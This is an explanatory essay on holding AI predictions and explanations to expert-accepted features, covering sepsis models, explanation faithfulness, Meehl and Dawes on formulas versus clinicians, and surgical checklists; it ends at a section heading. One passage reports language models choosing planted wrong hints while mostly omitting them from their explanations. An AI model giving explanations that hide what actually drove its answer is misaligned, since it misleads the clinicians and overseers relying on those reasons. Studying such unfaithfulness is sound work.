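# Holding AI explanations to rules experts already use, and the accuracy it may cost

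## What it means to hold a model to expert rules

Training fits a machine-learning model to whatever patterns in the data predict the answer, including patterns that nobody in the field would recognise as reasons. Holding the model to expert rules means restricting its predictions, or at least its explanations, to features that practitioners already accept as grounds for a judgment, such as the signs on a medical checklist or the criteria in a clinical guideline. A specialist can then check the model's output against familiar standards. The restriction may reduce accuracy if the excluded patterns carried real information, and an explanation may give accepted reasons while the prediction depends on others.

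Sepsis prediction is one example. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection, according to the definition quoted in *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis*. Suppose a model has to predict whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within 12 hours, using a record of timestamped measurements and drugs from the first two hours. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for explanations, describes two hypothetical models that both correctly predict a high risk. One explanation cites a temperature of 102°F (38.9°C), a raised heart rate and a positive result on SIRS, a standard screen for inflammation throughout the body. A patient is SIRS-positive when at least two of four signs are present: an abnormal temperature, a heart rate above 90, fast breathing, or an abnormal white blood cell count. The other explanation cites the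 patient's age, 37, and visible distress. A nurse could quickly confirm the SIRS result from the chart. Age is a warning sign for sepsis only from about 65, and the record has no entry for distress.

A doctor might notice a patient's age or distress, but hospital records also contain signals that play no part in a bedside assessment. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals from 2005 and 2006. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival more accurately than the result did. This is probably because hospitals draw routine blood samples in the early morning, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains, so a sample at an odd hour often means that someone was worried about the patient. A sepsis model could pick up the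 same signal, even though no guideline would list it.

### Inputs, combination and explanation

A feature is any quantity a model computes with. It may be a raw entry, such as the latest temperature, or something derived from the record, such as the number of blood tests in the past hour. An expert-sanctioned feature is one that practitioners already accept as a reason for a judgment. Expert rules can restrict which features the model computes with, how it combines them, or what its explanation cites. On the sepsis task, each restriction can apply without the other two.

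Restricting the inputs amounts to deleting columns from the data. Take qSOFA, a bedside score with one point each for an altered mental state, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less and a breathing rate of 22 or more, as *Prehospital qSOFA Is Associated with 30-Day Mortality Within Emergency Department Triage Strata* sets it out. If a model receives only those three measurements, the hour of the blood test cannot enter its calculation directly. The arithmetic is still wide open. A large collection of decision trees fitted to the three measurements might have the predicted risk drop between 24 and 26 breaths a minute and then climb again, because of noise in the training data. It would also output a bare number, with no explanation at all. (Concept bottleneck models apply a similar restriction inside a neural network: they first predict human-named concepts and then compute the answer from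 those alone.)

Rules about combination leave the columns as they are. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the general form. Training normally searches for the model *f* with the smallest average error on the data. With constraints, the search becomes:

minimise average Loss(*f*) + *C* × InterpretabilityPenalty(*f*), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(*f*)

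The last term is a hard rule that every candidate must satisfy. The penalty is softer, and the number *C* sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to reduce it. The formula can also include preferences about variables, but many of its uses concern only the model's form, such as having few terms or being monotonic, meaning that raising one feature can push the prediction in only one direction.

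Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested monotonicity using data from 85,432 prostate cancer patients. Two standard models trained on the same data had predicted that, over part of the range, ten-year survival would improve as the cancer stage got worse. The researchers asked clinicians which features should have a one-way effect, added these rules as training constraints, and kept all 23 features. Performance did not suffer. The equivalent rule for sepsis might be that predicted risk never falls as lactate rises (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen). A model could satisfy this rule and still use the hour of the blood test to make its predictions.

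A one-way rule does not ensure that the model uses the feature it constrains. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) reports that seven monotonic constraints on a model of bladder cancer recurrence removed every detected violation without reducing discrimination. But the constrained model barely used three of the features that the rules were meant to correct. Tumour stage fell to 17th in importance out of 18 predictors, and the model recovered its accuracy from the eleven unconstrained predictors. A urologist would be wrong to conclude from the rule that the model now weighed tumour stage properly.

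Expert rules can also be applied to the explanation alone. A language model could read the whole sepsis record and answer without restriction, then be instructed to justify its answer using only SIRS, lactate, blood pressure and other accepted criteria. This instruction constrains the text of the justification but not the computation behind the answer. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) contrasts a clinic's simple scoring rule with a chatbot that receives the same information about a heart patient. The chatbot recommends fast-tracking the patient and cites age and the heart trace, with one blood result still pending. When a staff member changes that result from pending to elevated, both the recommendation and the rationale change. The same edit has a defined effect under the scoring rule, but the clinicians have no stable set of factors against which to check the chatbot's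 change.

Some designs mix these restrictions. *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that takes a language model through SOFA, an organ-failure score central to the current sepsis definition, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the grades. In the worked example, a platelet count of 235 earns 0 points, a bilirubin of 1.8 earns 1, and the patient's total is 6. The model then repeats the sum with forecast values and must predict sepsis only if doctors suspect an infection and the total rises by at least two points. Here the forecast total is 5, so the answer is no. Anyone can redo the additions, but an expert cannot check the earlier step, where the model makes its "best guess" at the forecast values and the rules don't limit how it guesses.

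### Faithfulness

An explanation is any account of a prediction that a person receives, whether a list of weighted features or a paragraph of prose. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Havaldar and colleagues add expert alignment, the degree to which an explanation's claims match the criteria experts consider relevant. The explanation citing fever, heart rate and SIRS is plausible and expert-aligned, but it is unfaithful if the hour of the blood test produced the prediction.

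The explanation for a points score is the calculation itself, so there is little doubt that it shows how the score was reached. To check whether a language model's explanation shows how it reached its answer, someone has to intervene and see what changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that checklists for grading explanations verify what the text states but cannot establish why the model stated it.

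Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran such an intervention on 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered the question and listed clinical concepts as its reasons. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. In a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, deleting the heart defect changed the model's answer, but deleting the facial malformations did not. Deletion changed the answer for three of the five concepts cited in that case, but for only 23.3% of cited concepts across six models.

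That figure probably understates how much the models used what they cited. Fever and a high white cell count both point to infection, so deleting either one may leave a sepsis prediction unchanged even when both contributed. Bolla and colleagues say the method tests how sensitive the output is, and they make no claim about internal mechanisms. Other tests rely on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

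### Targets and measures of accuracy

Whether a restriction reduces accuracy depends on what counts as a right answer. An outcome target is something that happened, such as death, pain or survival, while an expert-label target is an expert's judgment, such as a grade or a diagnosis. Experts produce their labels largely from the features they accept, so a model limited to those features will tend to score well against an expert-label target, even if it misses signals that would have predicted the outcome.

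Sepsis falls in between. The moment it begins cannot be measured, as *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* (2017) points out, so researchers infer it from abnormal measurements and what doctors do. Havaldar and colleagues label a patient high-risk when the record shows fever, organ dysfunction and either a blood culture or at least two hours of antibiotics. Fever and organ dysfunction are facts about the patient, but the culture and antibiotics reflect a clinician's suspicion. The 2017 paper describes a patient whom its model flagged 17 hours before the first antibiotics and 36 hours before she met a definition of sepsis. Under a 12-hour prediction window, that alarm would count as an error.

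The overlap also makes some explanations circular. *T-FIX* lists early antibiotics or cultures among its nine expert criteria for sepsis, so an explanation that cites them counts as expert-aligned even though it cites part of the label. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, used antibiotics as predictors in the first version of its widely deployed sepsis model, although an alarm adds little once a doctor has ordered antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this choice among the possible causes of the model's poor performance.

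Studies of expert rules report accuracy mainly in four ways:

- Correlation (*r*) is how closely predictions and outcomes follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1.
- R-squared is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for: 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average outcome.
- The error rate is the share of cases in which the model gives the wrong answer.
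- The area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss achieves 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

Different measures of accuracy can give very different impressions of the same model. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. A model that never raised an alarm would have had an error rate of only 3.3% there, despite missing every case. The second version of Epic's model had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site. But when the alarm threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, such as whether 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% fall ill. *Performance evaluation of predictive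 AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends assessing calibration and clinical usefulness alongside AUROC.

The first version, a weighted sum of features, had scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second uses a more flexible combination of decision trees. Comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of the model's form, because Epic also revised its methods in other ways and tuned the new model to each site's patients.

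### Reasons for the constraint, and two worries

The most direct argument for expert rules is that a reviewer can check the result. A physician who knows the SIRS thresholds can use the chart to check whether a patient meets them, without knowing anything about machine learning.

Familiar features also make errors easier to spot. Rudin and colleagues cite COMPAS, a proprietary formula that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It could require more than 130 variables, and typing errors in them have affected its results. A wrong age or a patient's temperature of 12°C is easier to notice on a short list of familiar inputs. Experts can also notice when a feature affects the prediction in the wrong direction, which is how clinicians could object to a model that linked a worse cancer stage to better survival.

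Expert rules also matter for responsibility. Rudin and colleagues argue that when physicians cannot follow a model's reasoning, a tool meant to assist a decision ends up making it, and it is unclear who is responsible for the harm. If a clinician is competent to assess the model's stated grounds and accepts them, the clinician can more reasonably be held responsible for the decision, and so can the people who chose the criteria.

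The first worry is that expert rules may make a model less accurate. Vallon and colleagues favour clinical constraints because a model driven purely by data can learn anomalies, but they accept that one driven by clinicians may miss knowledge that only large volumes of data reveal. Accepted criteria also change. Experts devised the original SOFA score in the 1990s. The 2025 revision, summarised in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025), altered several thresholds and added treatment for delirium as a marker of brain dysfunction. A model confined to the old score could not have used that marker. Rudin and colleagues deny any general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they accept that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy. However, their claim concerns models that people can understand, and such a model may use a variable that no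 expert has yet accepted.

The other worry is hidden strategies, where the model's explanation satisfies the rule but something else determines its answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three commercial language models 100 medical exam questions, adding to each a hint that named a wrong option. Without the hints, the models had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. With them, they chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. A planted hint is a cruder influence than anything in a sepsis record, but the experimenters knew to look for it. If a model's explanation cites a fever and a raised heart rate, and both are on the chart, a clinician has no particular reason to check whether the answer depended on when the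 laboratory received the blood.

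## Experts choose the variables, a formula combines them

Long before machine learning, psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas that used the experts' own variables. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the results in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The title refers to two ways of combining information. In mechanical prediction, an equation, a graph or an actuarial table turns the facts of a case into a probability or an expected value. In clinical prediction, a human judge reaches a conclusion informally, "in the head", as Grove and Meehl put it. The distinction doesn't depend on where the facts came from, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient once it has been recorded as a number.

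Meehl found about 20 studies that compared both methods on the same cases, for instance in predicting which prisoners would stay out of jail on parole. The clinicians did not beat the formula in any of them. In 1966 Sawyer extended the review to studies in which the clinicians had extra information, such as an interview, and still found no advantage for them.

The main later summary is a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical prediction in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The pattern held across kinds of task and levels of experience, and clinicians did relatively worse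 when the information included an interview. In *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Pollock quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl put the clinicians' share of wins at no more than 5%.

An average advantage of 10% is modest, and ties were common. Even a tie favors the formula, because it is cheaper than an expert and always gives the same answer to the same case.

### What experts do well and what they do badly

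In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argued that expertise still matters despite Meehl's result, because people, and experts above all, are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". The formula only does the adding up, and it depends on experts to decide what to look at, judge how much of it is present, and know whether more of it is a good or a bad sign.

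Dawes's best illustration is Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded features of each one, and then rated the disease's overall severity. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The correlations were all close to zero, and some were in the wrong direction. Yet the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival when Einhorn combined them using multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit the outcome, so the doctors had seen the relevant signs but lost that information when they made their overall ratings.

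The study also shows how much the choice of target matters. A model trained to reproduce the doctors' overall ratings (an expert-label target) could have matched them perfectly and still been useless for predicting survival, whereas a model trained on survival with the same inputs would have had some predictive value. However, Dawes does not report how accurate the regression was, and rating the severity of a disease is not quite the same task as predicting how long someone will live.

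Dawes uses two applicants to graduate school to show why people find it hard to combine variables. One has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and an undergraduate grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that a strength in one measure should make up for a weakness in the other. But to decide how much, a judge needs to know how widely each number varies among applicants and how well each predicts success, and few judges know either. Judges may also weigh the same two numbers differently at different times.

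### The same variables, combined in different ways

Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, had tested this explanation in 1974 by varying only how the information was combined in several existing prediction tasks. In the largest, 29 clinical psychologists looked at 861 psychiatric patients' scores on the 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire, and judged whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. A later diagnosis, based on fuller information, served as the right answer. In two more tasks, students tried to predict the first-year grades of the same 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois from ten variables, including test scores and ratings by their peers. The students making the predictions were 80 others at Illinois and 41 at the University of Oregon.

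The fourth task was to predict how faculty would later rate 111 graduate students at Oregon, using each student's GRE score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. The human judge was the admissions committee. The last task was an artificial experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, in which people learned to estimate the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness.

The table gives the correlation between prediction and target for each method.

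| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

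Outside the ellipse experiment, the judges' own predictions correlate only weakly with the outcomes, between .19 and .37 when averaged over the judges. The lowest figure is the least reliable because it is based on only 23 of the 111 students, as the admissions committee's rating scale changed slightly from year to year. The committee had also already rejected the applicants it liked least, which tends to lower a correlation among those who remain.

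The model of the judge is a regression fitted to the judge's predictions. It estimates how much weight the judge gives to each variable on average, then applies those same weights to every case. Although it was not fitted to the actual outcomes, on average it predicted better than the judge in all five tasks. Individually, it beat 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists. The natural explanation is that each judge has a sensible policy but applies it inconsistently, and the regression keeps the policy and removes the inconsistency.

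If that fully explained the result, the judges' weights should do better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Corrigan therefore built 10,000 models per task with weights of random size. They standardized the variables to have the same average and spread, and fixed the direction of each one in advance, so higher test scores, for instance, had to count in a student's favour. On average the random models did about as well as the models of the judges, and clearly better on the faculty ratings. So the models of the judges succeeded mostly because they were consistent and had the directions right, and the sizes of the judges' weights contributed little.

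Unit weighting, which adds up the standardized variables with equal weights, did better still. It beat the average judge and the average model of a judge on every task.

The cross-validated regression, the conventional statistical method, fits the weights to the outcomes in one part of the data and measures accuracy in another. It beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients. The last column shows the highest correlation that any weights could have achieved on those cases. Nobody could know these weights in advance, so the column is an upper limit, and it applies only to models that add up the listed variables.

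These are old studies of narrow tasks. Three of the four realistic ones come from university psychology departments, and in all four the correct answer was a professional's grade, rating or diagnosis. The Hodgkin's study is a useful complement because its target was survival.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

Suppose there are *m* standardized predictors, each with some correlation *r*ᵢ with the outcome, and let *r̄* be their average correlation with each other. The correlation between their plain sum and the outcome is then:

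(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ) / √(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*r̄*)

The numerator is the sum's covariance with the outcome, and each predictor adds its own correlation with the outcome to it. The denominator is the sum's standard deviation, the square root of its variance. Each of the *m* predictors adds 1 to that variance, and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds the correlation between its members.

Suppose three predictors each correlate .3 with the outcome and .2 with each other. The numerator is .9, and the denominator is the square root of 3 + 3 × 2 × .2, or about 2.05. The sum therefore correlates .44 with the outcome, compared with .3 for each predictor alone. The correlation would be .52 if the predictors were unrelated to each other. If they were perfect copies, it would stay at .3, because the second and third would add nothing. Between those extremes, the sum of several mediocre predictors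 predicts the outcome better than the average predictor does alone.

In this example equal weights are also the best possible weights, because the three predictors are interchangeable. More realistically, the predictors would differ in quality. If their correlations with the outcome are .35, .30 and .25, and their correlations with each other stay at .2, the best weights are in the ratio 31 to 24 to 17, so the strongest predictor should count nearly twice as much as the weakest. But using those weights instead of equal ones raises the correlation only from .439 to .446. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that accuracy barely changes across a wide range of weights around the best ones. This happens because different weighted sums of the same variables tend to rank cases in much the same order. Even for two unrelated variables *X* and *Y*, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate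 at .80, and they correlate more strongly when *X* and *Y* are positively correlated.

Getting a predictor's direction wrong does more damage than misjudging the size of its weight, unless the misjudgment is extreme. If someone mistakenly counts one of the three interchangeable predictors as a bad sign when it is a good one, the correlation falls from .44 to about .19. This fits Dawes's division of labour, since experts can usually supply the directions. It also explains why a short list of accepted signs, each worth one point, can work respectably in medicine even if nobody estimated the points from data.

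Adding up signs assumes that each sign points the same way whatever the values of the others. Dawes calls such relationships conditionally monotone, and argues that experts are good at coding variables so that the condition holds. A weighted sum can work well even when the true formula is different. In the ellipse experiment, the true value of each ellipse came from multiplying its features in pairs and adding the products. No weighted sum can reproduce that exactly, but equal weights still reached a correlation of .97 with the true values.

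### When fixed weights cost accuracy

The psychiatric patients are the exception in the table. Fitted weights reached a correlation of .46, and equal weights reached .34. Squaring these correlations shows that fitted weights accounted for about 21% of the variation and equal weights for about 12%, so using one point per scale would have lost nearly half of the variation that the MMPI scores could explain. Equal weights did better for the 111 Oregon students, with a correlation of .48 against .38 for fitted weights.

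Much of the difference comes from the amount of data. Regression weights fitted to a small sample partly fit chance patterns that do not recur in new cases. Dawes's rule of thumb is that a regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights do better than equal ones. The MMPI data had 78 patients per scale, and the fitted weights lost no accuracy when Dawes and Corrigan tested them on new patients. The Illinois data had only nine students for each of the ten variables, and the correlation fell from .69 to .57.

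The Oregon result fits the rule less neatly. The weights for the three predictors were fitted to half the sample, about 18 students per predictor, and regression should begin to catch up in that range. A correlation measured on the other half, about 55 students, has a standard error of more than .1, so chance could explain much of the gap between .48 and .38.

When the predictors differ greatly in quality, equal weights lose accuracy however much data there is. If the three correlations in the earlier example are changed to .5, .3 and .1, their total is still .9, so equal weights still give .44, but the best weights now give .54. Those weights are in the ratio 13 to 6 to −1. The weakest predictor is a good sign when taken alone, but it gets a slightly negative weight because the little information it carries about the outcome is already present in the other two. An expert who knew only that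 it was a good sign would give it a point. Dawes also notes that the flat maximum seems to hold as long as the correlations among the predictors are not negative.

Sometimes there is no outcome to fit weights to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and both supporters and opponents had ballistics experts on their side. When Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, they named three criteria: stopping an attacker, not causing serious injury, and not endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these criteria. Since the policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion should count, Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The resulting choice had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Dawes points out in a footnote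 that the weights could do only limited harm here, because all but eight of the bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet.

### Better judges and broken legs

Critics of this research often replied that the studies had used the wrong experts, and that averages might hide a few outstanding judges. But only five of the 29 clinical psychologists did better than equal weights, and none did better than the fitted regression. Dawes also cites Libby's 1976 study of 43 bank loan officers, who tried to pick out the 30 firms in a set of 60 that would go bankrupt. Using five financial ratios they had requested, the officers got 74% right, slightly more than the 72% achieved by models of their own judgments. Libby presented this as a case where the model of the judge fails, though Goldberg later reversed the result by rescaling the ratios. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified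 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine officers did better.

Meehl himself raised a better objection. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, which has no variable for broken legs and will never have one for every such rare event. Meehl accepted this but denied that it helped clinicians much. A broken leg is an objective fact that is easy to establish and almost settles the question. He thought mental health professionals seldom have such good reasons for overriding a formula.

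A poor reason for overriding a formula can seem just as sound as a good one. Goldberg had devised a formula for diagnosing psychosis from the MMPI, and nobody had found a clinician who could beat it. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor nevertheless stopped using it because it made obvious errors. Clinicians notice the formula's absurd mistakes, while their own mistakes, which may be more numerous, look reasonable at the time. An exception can also harm someone else without anyone noticing. If a university admits an applicant with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score whose talents nobody looked for.

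There is little direct evidence on overrides. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025), a review of surgeons' predictions, includes one study in which four surgeons estimated the risk of death for 150 emergency patients from written case descriptions, with and without the output of a risk calculator. Seeing the calculator's figure improved the surgeons' predictions, but the calculator alone still did better, so on balance departing from its figure made their predictions less accurate. Written descriptions are an unfavourable setting for overrides, though, because the surgeons had only what someone had written down, while at the bedside they might notice an important fact that the calculator leaves out.

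Results from real patients are more mixed. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) includes five comparisons between a diagnostic rule and doctors who knew the rule's result and could override it. In two, the rule alone missed more cases of disease than the doctors did. In the other three, the rule and the doctors missed similar proportions of cases, but in two of those three the rule alone would have spared more patients further tests.

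### Why medical rules often fail to beat doctors

Those five comparisons are a small part of the review, whose main result seems to contradict Meehl. Sanders and colleagues looked for studies that tested both doctors' judgment and a diagnostic prediction rule (a formula that researchers derive statistically from past cases) on the same patients at the same stage. They found 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons. They compared the share of patients whom each method cleared, or classified as free of the disease, and the share of cleared patients who had it.

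The rule and the doctors missed similar proportions of cases in 36 of the 46 comparisons, and in nine of those 36 the rule cleared more patients. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons and fewer in two, and in those two it also cleared fewer patients.

A study of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, gives a typical result. Among 8,138 emergency patients, 7% had a clot. The study counted patients as cleared if their doctor put the probability of a clot below 15%. This cleared 67% of patients, of whom 3.0% had a clot. A rule called PERC, which clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present, cleared 24%, of whom 1.3% had one. These figures don't show that either method is more accurate, because PERC is set to be cautious and doctors could be equally cautious by clearing fewer patients. Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences in their review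 to thresholds of this kind.

The correlations in Dawes's table avoid the problem because they measure only how well each method ranks people. The medical comparisons also differ from his in the information available to the judges. His judges saw the same list of numbers as the formula, while the doctors had usually examined the patient and could use anything they saw or heard. *Comparing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction by Senior Emergency Resident's Judgment and Prognostic Models* notes that a modified SOFA score's advantage may have come from laboratory results the doctors had not yet seen, but that the doctors knew the patients' histories and picked up cues the score lacked.

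The studies also don't always separate the doctor's judgment from the rule. In many of them, doctors filled in a structured form listing the relevant signs, which may have sharpened their own judgment. Yang and colleagues point out that the Wells score, the rule researchers tested most often for pulmonary embolism, gives heavy weight to the clinician's own impression. In a study of 7,940 patients, the score performed almost the same as unaided judgment, clearing 69% of patients compared with 68% and missing 3.2% compared with 3.1%.

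Weaknesses in study design also make the comparison harder to interpret. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Some flaws favoured the rules, such as researchers calculating a score when they may already have known the diagnosis. Others may have favoured the doctors. In the three studies of ankle injuries, doctors knew that patients would have an X-ray anyway, or could easily have one, so saying "no fracture" carried little risk. In two of these studies, a well-known ankle rule looked less efficient than the doctors. But in a randomised trial that Sanders and colleagues cite, 79% of patients had X-rays when doctors applied the rule, against 99.6% when emergency physicians decided for themselves. A rule can therefore improve practice even if it is no better than doctors at diagnosis. *Clinical prediction rules for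 assisting diagnosis (2016)* likewise concludes that such rules may improve patients' outcomes in some conditions, although they do not clearly outperform clinicians.

Other reviewers have come to similar conclusions about accuracy. In *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017) reviewed 18 years of a leading emergency medicine journal. Only 15 of the 131 prospective studies of a decision aid had compared it with physicians. The reviewers added six comparisons from elsewhere, and the aid was superior in two of the 21. According to ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation*, one of those two was a neural network for patients with chest pain. Most of the aids in the survey were single tests, such as a scan or a blood marker, so the result is only partly about formulas.

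Surgery is closer to Meehl's pattern. Yang and colleagues collected 34 studies, with 33,657 patients, of surgeons' unaided predictions of death and complications. Nine of the studies compared surgeons with scoring tools at predicting deaths around the time of the operation, and in all nine at least one tool ranked patients better than the surgeons did. Where the tools were ahead, the margin was small, averaging .05 in AUROC. Some of it was probably illusory, because several researchers had tested a new tool on the same population they used to build it. For complications, no study found a statistically significant difference between surgeons and tools.

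Surgeons may also learn to combine information better. In one of the studies, they made predictions for a set of patients, found out what had happened to them, and then assessed a second set. Their AUROC rose from .78 to .90. Few experts get such systematic feedback in ordinary work, so part of their weakness at combining information may come from lack of practice.

Five studies in the review added the surgeon's own estimate to the formula as one more variable. In all five, the combined model ranked patients better than the same tool without the estimate, by an average of .04. At least one team tested its combined model on the same patients it had used to tune it, so the true gain may be smaller. Still, a gain makes sense if surgeons notice things the tools leave out. Two studies of surgeons' notes found that surgeons disagreed with the tools mostly because they had considered different variables.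 Recording the surgeon's impression as an input keeps that information and leaves the weighting to the formula, much as Meehl had proposed for clinical impressions.

### What nobody recorded

The comparisons in Dawes's table give the judge and the formula the same recorded variables, so they test only how well each combines information. The medical studies often give the doctor more information than the formula. In both designs, the formula gets only what experts thought worth recording. The evidence therefore bears on how to combine experts' variables, and it suggests that a simple sum often loses little accuracy compared with fitted weights, particularly when data are scarce. It cannot show how much accuracy a model loses by being limited to those variables. Einhorn's regression, for example, used only the features that the doctors had coded from each biopsy. If something else in the tissue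 also predicted how long the patient would live, neither the doctors' ratings nor the regression could have shown it.

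## Medical checklists as aids and as prediction rules

A checklist is another way for experts to write down what they think is worth recording, but medicine uses the word for three different tools. A surgical checklist helps a team remember steps its members already know, such as counting the sponges. A diagnostic checklist lists findings to look for or diseases to consider, and the doctor still draws the conclusion. A predictive checklist supplies the conclusion through a fixed rule, such as predicting a disease whenever at least three of six items are present.

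All three get much of their reputation from surgery. In *Learning predictive checklists from continuous medical data*, Makhija, de Brouwer and Krishnan (2022) cite the best-known surgical study to explain why checklists became popular in medicine, then present a method for learning predictive ones. Whether the surgical results support predictive checklists at all depends on why the surgical checklist worked, if it did.

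### Reminders in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm items aloud, such as that this is the right patient and that any antibiotics were given within the past hour. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was adopted and 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in cities including Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

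The researchers also recorded whether teams carried out six basic safety steps. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after it, which suggests that the reminders worked as intended. Results at one of the poorer hospitals fit this explanation well: the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But another hospital completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, and its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something other than remembering those steps must explain that drop, perhaps better teamwork from the new briefings, staff knowing they were being monitored, or chance.

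Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that surgery was improving anyway, though they kept the study under a year to make this less likely. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014), a much larger study that also lacked a comparison group, found almost no change. It used administrative records to compare the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals.

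Ontario's hospitals had less room for improvement, which may explain part of the difference. In the earlier study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries (from 0.9% to 0.6%) was not statistically significant either. But complications at those hospitals clearly fell, from 10.3% to 7.1%, so wealth cannot be the whole explanation. The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. Haynes and colleagues had a local leader at each site, told each hospital where its care was deficient, and helped train the staff. Ontario's hospitals adopted checklists under a provincial requirement to report their use, and a team can tick a box without having the conversation it stands for. Teams may also leave the form blank, as staff at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal did in 38% of emergency operations, according to *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*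 (2026).

### Checklists for making a diagnosis

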